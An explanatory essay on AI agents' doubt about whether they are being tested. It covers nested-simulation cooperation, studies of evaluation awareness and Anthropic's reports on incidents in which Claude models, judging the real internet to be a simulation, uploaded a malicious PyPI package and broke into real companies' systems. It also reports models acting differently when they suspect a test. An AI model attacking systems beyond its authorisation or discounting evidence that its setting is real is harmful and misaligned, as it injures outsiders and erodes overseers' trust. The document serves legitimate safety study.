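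An AI agent's doubt about whether it is being tested differs from a person's doubt about living in a computer simulation. A person who learned that they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world, and they still wouldn't know who was running it or why. An AI agent can know exactly how its developer tests it and be unsure only whether this run is a test, which makes its doubt purely self-locating, like that of Lewis's two gods.

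How hard it is to give a program the same input in a simulation as in reality depends on the task. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does too. Each writes a program that chooses how much to give, and they hand both programs to Cecile, whom they trust. Cecile can run the programs as often as she likes before the run that counts, and no program could tell which run that is. If the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems, which is much harder.

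### Cooperating through nested simulations

Two agents could use doubt about whether they are real to cooperate. Suppose they face the same choice as Dorothea and her twin. Each gets 3 if both keep quiet and 2 if both testify. If only one testifies, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Before choosing, they watch a simulation of themselves making the same choice. This doesn't help if the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, because an agent that has watched one then knows it is real and testifies.

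In a recursive joint simulation, the real agents watch a simulation before they choose, and so do the agents inside each simulation. Each time, there is a small chance that the device does not start another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost agents choose first, and the others see every choice made in the simulations below them before making their own. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs, which are all that any of the agents care about.

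If the device starts each further simulation with probability *p*, your credence that you are real should be 1 − *p*, however many simulations you have watched. Most rules for dividing credence among copies agree on this, because no two levels see the same number of simulations below them. Suppose both agents keep quiet unless they have seen somebody testify. If you are real, testifying gains you 2. If you are simulated, everyone above you will see it and testify, so the real you gets 2 instead of 3. When *p* is 0.99, testifying is therefore worth

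0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97

and you keep quiet. With these payoffs, the arrangement holds whenever *p* is at least 2/3.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to playing the original game forever, with each round counting *p* times as much as the one before. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. The folk theorem, a well-known result about repeated games, therefore applies. If *p* is high enough, almost any outcome can be stable, provided each agent gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent could insist on testifying against a quiet partner whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to let such agents choose for them only if they think they will gain.

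The arrangement fails if everyone knows the maximum number of simulations. An agent that has watched that many knows it is real, so it testifies. The agents one level down can predict this, so they have no reason to keep quiet either, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Large language models can often tell a test from genuine use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from genuine use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random genuine session, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest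 model did best within each of the three companies' model families. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

These scores may partly reflect writing style, since all six models that judged genuine coding sessions found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most genuine. The judges also classed genuine sessions as tests about half the time. Asking a model whether a session is a test may itself make it suspicious. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

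Other researchers examine models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models, with a score above 0.7 in each. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the distinction gets sharper with size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times as big as the smallest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

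In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could tell real use from a simulation. They recorded staff at the UK AI Security Institute using an AI coding assistant, then had another AI imitate the user and the computer's responses for the same tasks. When asked which of two transcripts was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models did much better when the test gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive, so they were recognising the task more than flaws in the imitation.

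In 17.1% of these sabotage scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview said unprompted that it might be in a test when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. Souly and colleagues point out that a model suspicious of high-stakes tasks in tests would probably be suspicious of the same tasks in real use. That makes the tests more representative, but it also means a model may doubt a real emergency because the stakes are high.

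Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, though according to the model's system card this had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation in which Mythos 5.1 behaved well while supporting an emotionally dependent user. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, not always reliably, suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise long before it said so. In other transcripts, the model took an unauthorised action when the same tool suggested that it thought the setting was fake. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it concludes that somebody is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing it does matters.

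### Mistaking the internet for a replica

In 2026 this doubt contributed to real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

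In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. When it encountered bot protection on the registration page, it remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When it came across many real web domains, it took them as signs of a very elaborate simulation. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 treated the security scanners running on them as scripted characters in the exercise. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

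Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

Mythos 5 had some reason to believe it was in a simulation, since its instructions described a closed exercise, and a good enough replica of the internet would also have bot protection and security scanners. But the real internet has them too, so they should never have counted as evidence for a simulation. Suppose you start 90% confident that you are in a crude simulation, 9% confident that you are in a perfect replica of the internet and 1% confident that you are on the real one. You then see something that you would always see on the real internet or in the replica, but only one time in a thousand in a crude simulation.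 Your confidence that you are on the real internet should rise from 1% to about 10%. A simulation is still more likely, but a 10% chance of attacking real people is a strong reason to stop.

Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings may not have explained its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet made it give up the original plan every time. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

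The second incident involved an unreleased research model, whose target shut down partway through the exercise. The model found the internet and spent a long time testing whether it was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but some replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage site was missing. The model classified 31% of this evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy classified 66% that way. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica and broke into a stranger's system, which it mistook for a target set up for other contestants. Eventually it recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

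The research model also considered that the real date might not be June 2026 and that the whole exercise might be running in a "future-dated" replica. The date was presumably right, since the model was on the real internet. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run and asked how likely its target was to be real, the model answered 5%, partly because it thought the clock was simulated. In a later simulated test, a model insisted that the year was 2025, so it treated security certificates dated 2026 as signs of a fake. Such mistakes likely happen because a model's training text ends at a certain date, so accurate information from later can look invented.

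In one of the other two incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption and never called its surroundings simulated. A model can therefore do the same kind of damage without doubting that the world is real.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond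 the exercise.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the models' training, but it suggested that training mostly in simulations may bias models towards thinking they are in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a fake website or application and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated, which was true.

Testing whether newer models have improved is hard because the test is itself a simulation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the setting was fake. The newer models reached this conclusion less often, and were less likely to do harm when they did.

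### Which mistake costs more?

A model that mistakes an exercise for the real thing may stop too early and fail a task it could safely have finished. A model that mistakes the real thing for an exercise may hurt somebody. Suppose that finishing an exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company costs 1,000. If your credence that the company is real is *r*, going ahead is worth

(1 − *r*) × 1 − *r* × 1,000

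which is positive only if *r* is below about 0.001. Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%, and when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its answer to 1–2% or less. Even 1% would be ten times too high.

The problem remains even if a model correctly estimates the probability that it is in a simulation. If 999 out of 1,000 such exercises really are simulated, a model that always goes ahead gains a total of 999 in the simulated ones and loses 1,000 in the real one. Its behaviour in the simulations also matters, as in Newcomb's problem, because developers use it to decide how far to trust the model.

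Training a model to be cautious may also make it less useful. Anthropic had some impossible training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it couldn't complete them. It left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the resulting version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out was probably a mistake. A company could also reduce the penalty for stopping. When Anthropic replayed the second incident from the point where the target shut down, and offered the research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model took the offer every time.

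A model that refused to do anything that would be harmful if its surroundings were real could never take part in a hacking exercise. It needs to be told which systems it has permission to attack, and none of the instructions in the four incidents specified this. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's harmful steps with a reminder to leave systems alone if the task didn't name them, the model stopped at once 90% of the time. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time.
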